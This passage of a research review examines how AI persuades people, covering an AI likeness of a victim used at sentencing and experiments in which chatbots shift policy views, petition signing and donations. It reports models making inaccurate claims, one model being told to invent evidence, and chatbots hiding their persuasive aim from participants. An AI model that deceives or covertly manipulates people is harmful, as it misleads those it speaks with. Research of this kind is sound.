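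The video's content makes its effect on the sentence harder to judge. A message of forgiveness would normally be expected to shorten a sentence, but Lang imposed the longest one he could, which his remarks show the family had explicitly demanded. The video could still have lengthened the sentence by making Pelkey seem more real and his death a greater loss. It could equally have softened a judge who was already inclined to be severe, or made no difference.

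Horcasitas's manslaughter sentence was harsher than prosecutors had requested, but according to Lamm, he would spend less time in prison overall than they had sought. He also received a sentence of more than two years for endangerment, because one of his shots had hit another car. Prosecutors wanted him to serve the two sentences one after the other, but Lang let him serve them at the same time. Somebody could therefore cite the video as the cause of either the harsher manslaughter sentence or the more lenient total.

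Lang's praise for the video doesn't show whether it affected the sentence, because people's ratings of a vivid message are a poor guide to its effect. A judge may warmly thank a grieving family for a video that didn't change his decision, or be moved by one without noticing. The appeals court did not have to resolve this, because it only had to decide whether the sentencing had been fair. A finding that the video "played a role" is enough for that decision, but it doesn't establish how many months, if any, the video added.

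We would need to know what sentence Lang would have passed if Wales had read her script aloud. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, made this comparison when she argued that the video conveyed an authenticity that a relative reading the same words would not. In experimental terms, she was claiming that the video had a vividness advantage.

The new sentencing may come close to providing that comparison. In early October 2026 it had no firm date, but Gault reported that Lang would again be the judge and that Wales was prepared to read the likeness's words herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. The result still won't isolate the effect of the video, because Lang has already seen it and now knows that a higher court thinks he gave it too much weight. The ruling may lead him to impose a shorter sentence, or his memory of the video may lead him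 to impose the same one.

### Photographs and victim statements in experiments

Researchers have tested more familiar kinds of emotional evidence in randomized experiments. Grady, Reiser and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Gruesome Photographic Evidence on Legal Decisions*, combined experiments in which mock jurors judged a case with or without gruesome photographs. The photographs moved decisions toward the prosecution, but the average effect was small.

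Some of that effect may have little to do with gore. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) showed some mock jurors gruesome photographs, others neutral photographs and others none. Jurors who saw either kind of photograph convicted more often than those who saw none.

Experiments on victim impact statements disagree more sharply. In *A Heavy Thumb on the Scale*, Paternoster and Deise (2011) randomly assigned people to watch a capital sentencing hearing with or without testimony from the victim's family. Those who saw the testimony were much more likely to favour a death sentence. In *The Effects of Victim Impact Statements on Sentencing Decisions*, Davis and Smith (1994) randomly assigned nearly 300 real felony cases in the Bronx and found that judges who received a written impact statement did not pass harsher sentences.

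The second study is closer to the Arizona case in one important way, because it used experienced judges, who have heard many grieving families and know roughly what similar offenders receive. But those judges read a written summary instead of hearing from a relative in person. The mock trial with the spilled guacamole is also an imperfect comparison, because its vivid details influenced verdicts only after two days, whereas Lang passed sentence at the same hearing.

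These studies compare a victim statement with no statement, so they estimate the effect of hearing a statement, not the added effect of making it more vivid. None of them used an AI likeness. A suitable experiment would give everyone the same case and script, with a relative reading the script aloud to one group and an AI likeness speaking it to another. It would also need angry and forgiving versions of the script, because greater vividness should lengthen sentences when the script demands punishment and shorten them when it pleads for mercy.

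Suppose the likeness had only the advantage of about 0.1 SD that ordinary video has over a transcript. If sentences for similar manslaughters had a standard deviation of two years, that advantage would be about ten weeks. Those weeks would matter a great deal to the person serving them, but nobody could detect the difference by looking at a single sentence of 10.5 years.

### Persuading one official

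A campaign that reaches a million voters can expect an effect near the average, because people who respond strongly offset those who recoil. Wales had one judge and one attempt, so the average is less useful for predicting her result, and the wide variation between vivid messages matters more than their small average advantage.

Wales also had Lang's attention from the start, and she thought he was "fixated" on the video. A persuader who knows who will decide can also tailor the message to that person, for example by reading a judge's past rulings. The persuader can spend far more on that message than a campaign could spend on one voter.

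A video that moved every voter by one point might not change an election result. In sentencing, a small change in a judge's feelings can add months in prison, because judges are legally expected to use their discretion within a range that can span several years.

Courts, however, have protections that voters lack. The other side can object and answer, the judge gives reasons in public, and a higher court can undo the result, as it did here after 17 months. But the appeals judges could infer that the video had mattered to Lang only because he praised it aloud. If he had said nothing about it and passed the same sentence, they would have had much less evidence. Many other officials, such as those who rule on asylum claims or benefits, decide alone and may never have to say which part of a file influenced them.

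## AI conversations about policy: facts against stories

Wales had written every word of the Arizona courtroom video beforehand, so it couldn't respond to the judge's doubts. A chatbot can answer objections as they come up, and whoever runs it can change its style with a few lines of instructions. Researchers can therefore use chatbots to compare how well stories and facts persuade, by assigning the instructions at random while keeping the AI models and topics the same.

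The results so far favour facts. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the Washington think tank AEI, says the findings challenge "decades of conventional wisdom" in campaigning. It contrasts campaign messages that play on fear, anger and hope with chatbots that persuade by calmly discussing evidence. Whether the findings really challenge that wisdom depends on what the researchers told the chatbots to do.

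### Eight instructions for persuading someone

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In total, 76,977 British adults took part in three studies, which used 19 AI models and covered 707 political positions, such as investing in high-speed rail or cutting immigration. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

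For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts, which are written instructions for the model. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares the other seven prompts with the basic prompt, averaged across the studies. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims the AI made per conversation in the third study.

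| Prompt | What it told the AI to do | Effect compared with basic prompt | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, research and expert opinion | +2.29 pp | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 pp | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people hold this view | +0.04 pp | 12.0 |
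| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories and invite the person's own | −0.02 pp | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the issue with the person's values | −0.78 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, then argue | −1.53 pp | 2.4 |

Storytelling made no difference on average (p = 0.92), and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an advantage or disadvantage of much more than half a point. Individual results ranged from 0.75 points better than the basic prompt to 0.80 points worse, but none was statistically significant.

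The stories still persuaded people. Conversations with the basic prompt moved attitudes by 8.34 points and those with the information prompt by 10.60, so the storytelling conversations must have moved them by about 8.3. Facts therefore beat stories by a little over 2 points, roughly the same as the advantage of political video over a transcript. Both kinds of conversation were far more persuasive than most messages researchers have tested in other formats.

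Having a conversation with the AI, rather than reading a message from it, affected attitudes more than the conversation's style did. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word message written by the AI instead of talking with it. Conversations moved attitudes by 2.9 points more than the message when GPT-4o produced both, and by 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5.

A smaller American project contradicts that point but also found that elaborate techniques add little. Argyle et al. (2025) had GPT-4 argue with people about immigration and schools, using a range of approaches. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), participants moved about 2.5 to 4 points toward the opposing side, and neither personalised messages nor interactive chats did better than one generic message. Motivational interviewing,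 in which the persuader draws out people's own reasons to change, was often the least effective method. It resembles deep canvassing, which came last in the British experiments.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the ranking to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether true or not. An AI model counted almost 467,000 such claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

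Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, although with only eight prompts the uncertainty interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Consistent with this, the prompts that left participants feeling they had learned a lot also changed their attitudes most.

But the number of claims can't be all that matters. In the third study, the information prompt produced about 17 more claims than the basic one. At 0.3 points each, these should have added about 5 points, but the information prompt was only 2.8 points more persuasive, so later claims may add less than earlier ones. The norms prompt is a clearer exception, because it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt in that study but was 0.9 points less persuasive. Its instructions were to cite local support,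 endorsements and growing momentum. People may learn less about whether a policy is good from hearing who supports it than from hearing what it would do.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation. They count this as support for their account because claims and persuasion rose together. But at 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about a third of a point. The rest must have come from something else in the replies, such as better arguments, a better tone or claims more relevant to the person.

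### More claims, less accuracy

The information prompt also made the AI less accurate. The table shows the share of claims in the third study that an AI fact-checker with web search rated more accurate than inaccurate.

| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72% | 82% |
| Grok-3 | 45% | 73% |

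Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims than the reason they persuade. A model that has to produce 20 or 30 facts in a few minutes may run out of well-established ones. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (−0.73 points, p = 0.16).

These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but people can't be relied on to notice any that remain. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which several of the same researchers published in 2026, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

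In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The 2026 paper cites their work as evidence that supplying information is a highly effective strategy, but it also cites a later paper by Costello and others in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. An AI that persuades by offering a lot of relevant information might therefore leave people better or worse informed, depending on who instructs it and how carefully it checks what it tells them.

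### AI against champion debaters

Until recently, AI wasn't clearly better than people at persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 SD). The studies varied widely, and most used short written messages from models that are now obsolete.

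*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested newer models against much stronger opponents. Its first three studies used ten British policy issues and the same 0 to 100 scale. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers compared each group of participants with people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

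| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

In the first two studies, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

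The AI had an advantage in length and speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second study, the researchers therefore limited one group of AI conversations to roughly the debaters' length and speed. In that group, the AI no longer had a lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6).

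Slowing the AI down also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The fit was weaker when they counted only accurate claims (R² = 0.75).

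The R² of 0.89 comes from only 13 averages, and the groups differed in much more than their claims. The length limit also changed several things at once. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less, but they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 or 7 points each. The experiment shows that length and speed matter, but it gives less direct evidence that claims are the reason.

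The number of claims alone doesn't easily explain how persuasive the coached debaters were. Coaching let them study the AI that had beaten them, and they then made 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect did not rise significantly (1.0 point, 95% CI −0.5 to 2.5). They still made fewer than five claims per conversation, while the slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Something else about the debaters must have compensated for their making fewer claims. They may have chosen better arguments, seemed more human, or told a good story at the right moment.

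### Stories told by human persuaders

In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

This counts against the idea that people could out-persuade a fact-heavy AI by appealing to emotion. But nobody assigned the strategies at random. Persuaders might have turned to stories when they knew little about an issue or when facts weren't working, and either would make stories look weaker than they are. The comparison also groups stories with two quite different techniques.

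These studies also did not test an AI that made emotional appeals. Every model in all three used the information prompt, because it had worked best in the earlier experiments. The debaters lost to an AI that relied on facts, and the results don't show how they would have done against one that told moving stories.

### Emotional and logical messages from AI

Other researchers have varied how emotional an AI's writing is, but their evidence is thinner. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier papers, by Simchon and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, as suggesting that emotional prompts produce less persuasive messages than prompts for logical, unemotional ones. This fits the British results but adds little to them, because those results come from comparing eight randomised prompts in tens of thousands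 of conversations, while both earlier papers mainly addressed other questions. Simchon and colleagues studied messages tailored to the individual, and Bai and colleagues compared AI-written policy messages with human-written ones.

Marusich and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 320 people. Participants made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with help from an AI's prediction. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The neutral explanation made people follow the AI more often. The extreme version, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, had no clear effect on how often people followed the AI, although the researchers had expected it to have the largest. With 80 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the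 styles. Still, it suggests that more intense language does not reliably make people trust an AI.

The AI debaters in the 2026 studies also fit this pattern. They beat their human opponents even though they used fewer emphatic words, which express certainty or exaggerate a point.

Stories written by AI have had mixed success. Hölbling and colleagues include a study of health messages in which ChatGPT's stories did not outperform stories by human authors. It compared authors rather than formats, so it can't show whether the facts would have been more persuasive without a story.

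In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either debated a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a statement by one. People's opinions barely changed on average, while the chatbot's stated position drifted toward theirs. Shifts on either side occurred most often in exchanges where the participant had told a personal story. This recalls the doorstep conversations in which canvassers asked voters about their own experiences. But people willing to talk about their lives may simply have been more open to changing their minds already.

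### Does this mean that emotion is weak?

In the experiments, current AI models were more persuasive about policy when told to use facts than when told to use stories. This could be because emotional content is weak, but the results have several other possible explanations.

An AI has no personal experiences to tell stories about. The storytelling prompt included praise for the power of "authentic personal narratives" and an instruction to talk about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person". The model had spoken to nobody, so it had to make the person up. Participants knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, so an anecdote about someone it met online may have struck them as odd or plainly false. Statistics don't have this problem because they don't depend on who quotes them.

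This problem may be fixable. Kalla and Broockman found that canvassers could reduce prejudice by showing a video of a woman whom neither they nor the voter knew. An AI could similarly pass on the documented experience of a real patient or refugee. Hackenburg and colleagues tested stories that the AI invented, so we can't tell from their result how well it would do with real ones.

The prompts also differed in many ways. The information prompt contained instructions to give new facts, expert opinion and answers to common misconceptions, and to build a logical case rather than appeal to emotion. It also included an instruction to use analogies that "make abstract concepts concrete", a form of vividness. The storytelling prompt included an instruction to weave facts into the stories. The 2-point gap therefore doesn't measure the vividness advantage. Measuring that would require comparing two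 chatbots that make the same claims, one with emotional detail and one without.

Stories also leave less room for evidence. If evidence is what persuades people about policy, spending a few hundred words on a nurse and her patients has a drawback even if the story helps. The results for the mixed prompt weakly suggest this. That prompt let the AI combine facts with stories and other techniques, and it was about a point less persuasive than the information prompt while producing far fewer claims. The lack of room may have hurt deep canvassing even more, because its prompt told the AI to understand the person's views before offering any evidence, in conversations that averaged only seven turns. A persuader may give up much less by listening on a doorstep, where nobody can recite 20 facts in ten minutes without losing the listener.

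We also can't be sure that the models told good stories. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations and found that the models mostly used their assigned strategy, but Hackenburg and colleagues caution that no human checked those grades. Even if the grades are right, a model could have told an emotional story as instructed without telling it well.

All of these conversations took place in text, which may have weakened the stories more than the facts, because a written story lacks the voice and face that might make it moving. Still, we shouldn't expect speech or video to change the result much. Video had only a small advantage over text in earlier experiments, and the 2026 paper cites a field experiment in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. A speaking AI would also lose some of the advantage it gets from writing quickly, because it would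 have to speak at a speed people can follow.

Facts may also have persuaded people more than stories did without much reasoning on their part. The researchers offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. The data don't show which of these explanations is right. People's inability to spot false claims is consistent with the last one but doesn't prove it, since someone can think carefully about a false statistic and still have no way of knowing that it's false.

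If a long list of claims persuades mainly because its length makes the case seem strong, the AI would be using a different shortcut from emotion, and it would be misleading to say that evidence persuaded better than emotion. Researchers could test this by varying the quality of the claims while keeping their number the same, much as Smith and Shaffer did with strong and weak arguments. If 30 trivial facts persuaded people as much as 30 important ones, people would be responding to the quantity.

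Finally, the experiments measured paid participants' agreement with policies, so they can't show whether stories would be better than facts at getting a stranger to start the conversation or a supporter to act.

### How long the effects last

In Graeber and colleagues' experiment with restaurant reviews, stories overtook statistics in persuasive effect within a day. The comparison of AI prompts used ratings made right after the conversation, so it could have missed a similar reversal.

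One month after their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Suppose a conversation led by facts moves someone by 10.6 points, and 40% of that shift, or about 4.2 points, remains after a month. A conversation led by stories, which starts at 8.3 points, would have to keep just over half of its effect to match that. This is plausible given how differently the effects of the restaurant reviews faded, but less so given Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis, in which the advantage of narratives hardly changed over time.

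The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 paper, in which 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Straight after | 5–10 months later | 95% CI for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of the AI's effect survived, and the AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans. Its effect didn't fade faster than theirs. This is some evidence that its long, rapid messages didn't work only by giving people no time to object, since such an effect might be expected to fade faster than that of the humans' shorter messages. However, the humans' remaining effect is so uncertain that it is difficult to compare the two rates of decline.

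A campaign that assumed the 12.9-point effect would last until polling day would overestimate its influence several times over, so the timing of a conversation may matter as much as its content.

The doorstep conversations about immigration that included stories shifted policy views by about 3 points after a week and about 2 points months later. An AI conversation packed with facts had more than four times the initial effect, but that effect later fell to about the same level. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the studies differ in country, topic and method. The canvassers' first survey also came a week after the visit, when any rapid early fading would already have happened. A trial could test whether the effects of stories last longer by giving some people a story-led AI conversation and others a fact-led one, then surveying both groups months later.

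## AI conversations that ask for petitions and donations

A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as sign, give or vote. The experiments in which facts beat stories measured only whether people agreed with a policy. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities have since run two preregistered experiments in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions. In total, 14,779 UK adults took part, some in both experiments.

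The petitions came from established organisations and covered subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for one petition on a seven-point scale, then exchanged typed messages with an AI model for two to ten turns. In most conversations, the model was instructed to persuade the person to sign and not to reveal that aim. About a fifth of participants, the control group, discussed an unrelated subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

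People could sign the petition within the survey, so the researchers didn't have to rely on self-reports. After the conversation, a window opened where anyone who wanted to sign entered their name and email address, which went to the petition's own website. The researchers didn't store these details, so they couldn't check later whether the names were genuine. Still, entering an email address is much better evidence of action than saying you intend to sign.

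In the second experiment, which had 9,950 participants, talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points compared with the control group, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. This effect can't be compared directly with the 10-point effects on policy attitudes, which were measured on a rating scale.

The figure also doesn't show how much the AI's arguments contributed. The control group had read about the petition, but no AI had discussed it with them or urged them to sign, and no group received a simple request without persuasion. Some of the 19.7 points may therefore come from just being asked by an AI that had spent several minutes on the subject.

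### Eight ways of asking

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 participants for each. One relied on emotion and vivid imagery, so it is the closest thing in AI research to a test of whether emotional appeals get people to act.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice |
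| Implementation intentions | Have the person plan when, where and how to act |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Issue information | Give new facts and expert findings about the problem |
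| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves |
| Combined | Use any of the others, or none |

The combined strategy increased signing the most, by 23.7 points, and issue information increased it the least, by 16.2, with emotional activation in between. An AI that aroused empathy and outrage and an AI that recited research findings both got many more people to sign than an unrelated chat did.

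Chance could explain many of the differences between strategies. With 1,000 people per strategy, two strategies have to be about 4 points apart before the difference is clearly more than luck. The whole range was 7.5 points, so emotional activation was less than 4 points from the middle, and there is no good reason to single out emotion as unusually strong or weak. Even if all eight strategies were equally effective, we would expect a gap of 4 or 5 points between the best and worst. The actual gap is somewhat larger, so the combined strategy probably does beat issue information, but the order of the strategies in between could easily change in another experiment.

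The choice of strategy mattered much more for attitudes than for signing. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 SD, which is practically zero, to 0.25 SD, and some were not statistically significant. The least effective strategy for signing still had about two-thirds of the effect of the best one, compared with less than a tenth for attitudes. Issue information was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes, which agrees with the earlier finding that conversations with more factual claims are more persuasive.

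None of these comparisons isolates the effect of vividness, because the emotional strategy combined imagery with appeals to injustice and invitations to take someone else's point of view.

### Why attitudes and signatures came apart

Across the strategies and prompts they tested, the researchers found no evidence that those with larger effects on attitudes also had larger effects on action. So you can't predict which strategy will collect the most signatures from which one changes the most minds. This finding compares strategies, though, and people's own opinions still mattered, since the AI increased signing mostly among those who had already supported the petition before the conversation.

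The researchers explain the gap with a distinction from the study of elections, between persuading people who disagree and mobilising people who already agree. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition. Suppose an AI talks to two people about a petition to let asylum seekers work. One is against it, and the evidence moves her from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale, but she still doesn't want to sign. The other rates the petition 7 both before and after, and signs because the AI persuades him to do it now instead of later. An attitude test would record the change in her but miss the AI's effect on him, even though he is the one who signed.

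This may also explain why issue information was least effective at getting people to sign. A supporter who already thinks facial recognition is dangerous gains little from another report about its dangers, but might respond to a reminder that signing takes a minute.

The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings were already so near the top of the scale that they had little room to rise, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. However, they had not preregistered the analysis that separated supporters from everyone else, so a new experiment should test the pattern directly.

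The correlation also rests on only eight pairs of numbers, one for each strategy, even though thousands of people took part. With so few pairs, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. The effects on signing also fell in a narrow range, and a good part of that range is noise, which tends to pull the measured correlation towards zero. The strongest evidence for a gap is therefore the reversal for issue information, which was near the top on one outcome and at the bottom on the other, together with the first experiment. In that experiment, too, people's sense of having learned something was correlated with changes in attitude but hardly at all with changes in behaviour.

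Researchers who measure an AI's persuasive power only by changes in attitude could therefore make two mistakes. They might miss the effect on supporters, who can sign, donate or turn out without changing their attitude ratings. They might also conclude that emotional appeals are a minor concern because facts are better at changing opinions, when the ranking for action may be quite different. The second mistake would have had limited consequences here, because no strategy was far behind the others in signatures, but attitude ratings alone would not have shown this.

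### Raising money for Save the Children

Many of the same researchers then tested whether an AI was better at raising money than professional fundraisers. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports this as the fourth study in the project that set AI against champion debaters. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £824,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

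Participants had a typed conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, or discussed a non-political topic with an AI. The typical fundraising conversation lasted ten minutes. Participants then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The researchers told the AI to use only the impact-information strategy, which meant giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

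| | Extra given, compared with control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3 pp of the bonus | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI minus canvassers | 14.7 pp | 11.3 to 18.1 |

Since the bonus was £1, each point is a penny per person. The AI raised about 21p more per person than the control conversation, and the canvassers about 7p more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is less certain than the 14.7-point gap between them. The ratio depends on how much people would have given anyway, which is estimated from a control group of only 341 people. It would be very different if the canvassers' true effect were near either end of its interval.

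The AI persuaded 6 more people in every 100 to give something than a canvasser's appeal did, and its donors gave about 13p more on average. The second difference is a little harder to interpret because the two sets of donors are not random groups. But the AI's extra donors were presumably among the more reluctant people, who would probably lower the average.

The test favored the AI in some ways. Canvassers normally talk to people, but here they had to type. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so canvassers could not paste in prepared answers, while the AI could produce a long reply almost instantly. In the earlier studies, slowing the AI and shortening its messages removed its lead over the coached debaters. The researchers did not try this for donations, so we don't know how much of the 14.7 points came from speed. We also don't know how canvassers would have done face to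 face.

### Did people give because they were moved?

After the conversation, participants rated their partner on 14 statements, two for each of seven possible reasons for giving. One of the seven was emotional activation, and the AI scored higher on it than the canvassers did. That difference alone doesn't show that the AI raised more money because it stirred more emotion.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the ratings measure how people perceived their partner, so they can't show which strategies the partner used. The AI was told to focus on what donations achieve, yet people rated it higher on all seven reasons and all 14 statements. The largest gaps were for helping them plan when and how to act (15.0 points) and for leading them step by step toward a commitment (12.6 points). Information about impact, the one strategy the AI was told to use, came third, at 10.3 points. The most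 likely explanation is that people who found the conversation convincing gave it good marks for everything.

Even accurate ratings would not show why the AI raised more money, because the researchers did not randomly assign feelings. Studies of absorption in stories and fear of cigarette warnings have the same problem. The AI may have raised more simply because it wrote more and answered questions better. To test the role of emotion, researchers would need to randomly assign people to an AI that tries to arouse it or one that doesn't, then compare their donations. The petition experiment made this comparison for signatures, and trying to arouse emotion was not notably more effective.

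Facts about impact can be moving, too. A statement that someone's 50p will pay for a particular child's treatment is concrete, which is part of the definition of vividness, and it may arouse sympathy without describing suffering. The letter about Rokia also explained how the money would help, which may account for some of its apparent effect. The AI in the donation study used only one strategy, so its success doesn't show that facts about impact raise more money than a sad story would.

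About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so any lasting lead was at most about a third of the original. The control group was so small that the follow-up could have missed an effect of a few pence.

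This matters less to a charity than fading attitudes do, because the charity keeps the money it has already raised. A petition also keeps its signatures. An AI that asked for monthly donations might turn a brief effect into lasting income, as the Kurdi photograph did, but the researchers did not test this.

### Messages that move people without making them act

Emotional messages that people only read or watch have a weaker record of producing action. *The Effects Of Digital Advocacy* (Polanco, 2026), a study for the animal advocacy research organisation Faunalytics, tested online videos and articles about farmed animals. A single exposure affected people emotionally but did not change their behaviour, and some of the tactics backfired with audiences who are usually sympathetic. In the petition experiments, by contrast, sympathetic people were the easiest to persuade. The kind of action may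 explain the difference, because changing how you treat farmed animals takes continued effort, while signing a petition to help pigs takes a minute.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reports that six messages each changed several of Americans' attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the messages tested increased donations to environmental causes. Some AI strategies had the opposite effect, raising petition signing while barely changing support for the petition. Using a single rate to predict actions from attitude changes would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases.

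Outrage, one of the feelings the emotional AI strategy was meant to arouse, may do more to spread a petition than to get it signed. Neuroscience News reports that Stefan Leach of Lancaster University and colleagues analysed more than 1.2 million posts on X. Posts expressing moral outrage got more likes and reposts, but the petitions didn't get more signatures. Language about helping others or about a shared group identity went with more signatures but less engagement. PsyPost notes that the data are observational, so the wording may not have caused these differences. People may repost an angry message because it expresses what they feel, and then consider their part done.

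These results don't contradict the AI experiment, in which arousing empathy and outrage increased signing. The AI had a person's attention for several turns, could answer their doubts, and led up to a request they could act on in the next window. A post or video has none of these advantages. The studies differ in many ways, so we can't say which difference matters most. But every strategy tested in the same conversational setting increased signing, so it would be wrong to credit the increase to emotion.

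### Paid participants and cheap actions

Everyone in the petition and donation studies was taking a paid survey, so the AI already had their attention. The petition researchers suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle to AI persuasion than finding the right technique. Suppose a campaign offers a chat with an AI to 1,000 people and 50 accept. If each conversation raises the chance of signing by 19.7 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 10 signatures. Switching from the worst strategy to the best would add about four more, while doubling the number who accept would add about ten.

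The actions also required little of participants. Signing took a minute and an email address, and the donations came from money that participants had only just received. Neither result shows whether an AI could persuade people to give £100 from their savings, get vaccinated or vote for a different party. The petitions in the second experiment came from recognised groups such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust, and several of the causes, like protecting trees or caring for disabled children, are hard to object to. An unknown organisation with a divisive demand would have fewer supporters to mobilise and might meet more suspicion.

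The AI also concealed its purpose. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. An AI that presents accurate facts but hides that it is meant to get a signature doesn't fit neatly into either category. People might have signed less often if they had known, so the effect might be smaller for charities and campaigns that would have to disclose their chatbot's purpose.

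Evidence from settings other than surveys is sparse and less impressive. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when the petition site Change.org added an AI writing tool. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and compared changes over time between those affected by the tool and those that were not. The tool changed how people wrote their petitions but did not make the petitions more successful. However, it only helped people write a fixed text and did not talk to each potential signatory, so the study provides little evidence about what a chatbot on the same site could do.

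Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuaders this powerful are available to every campaign and intelligence agency, we ought to see their effects by now, and that we don't. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, thinks that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Both may be right, but the absence of visible effects is weak evidence about petitions and donations. A charity that raised more money with a chatbot would have no obligation to publish the figures, and without a control group it might not know how much of the increase was due to the chatbot.

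## How AI developers and regulators test for persuasion and manipulation

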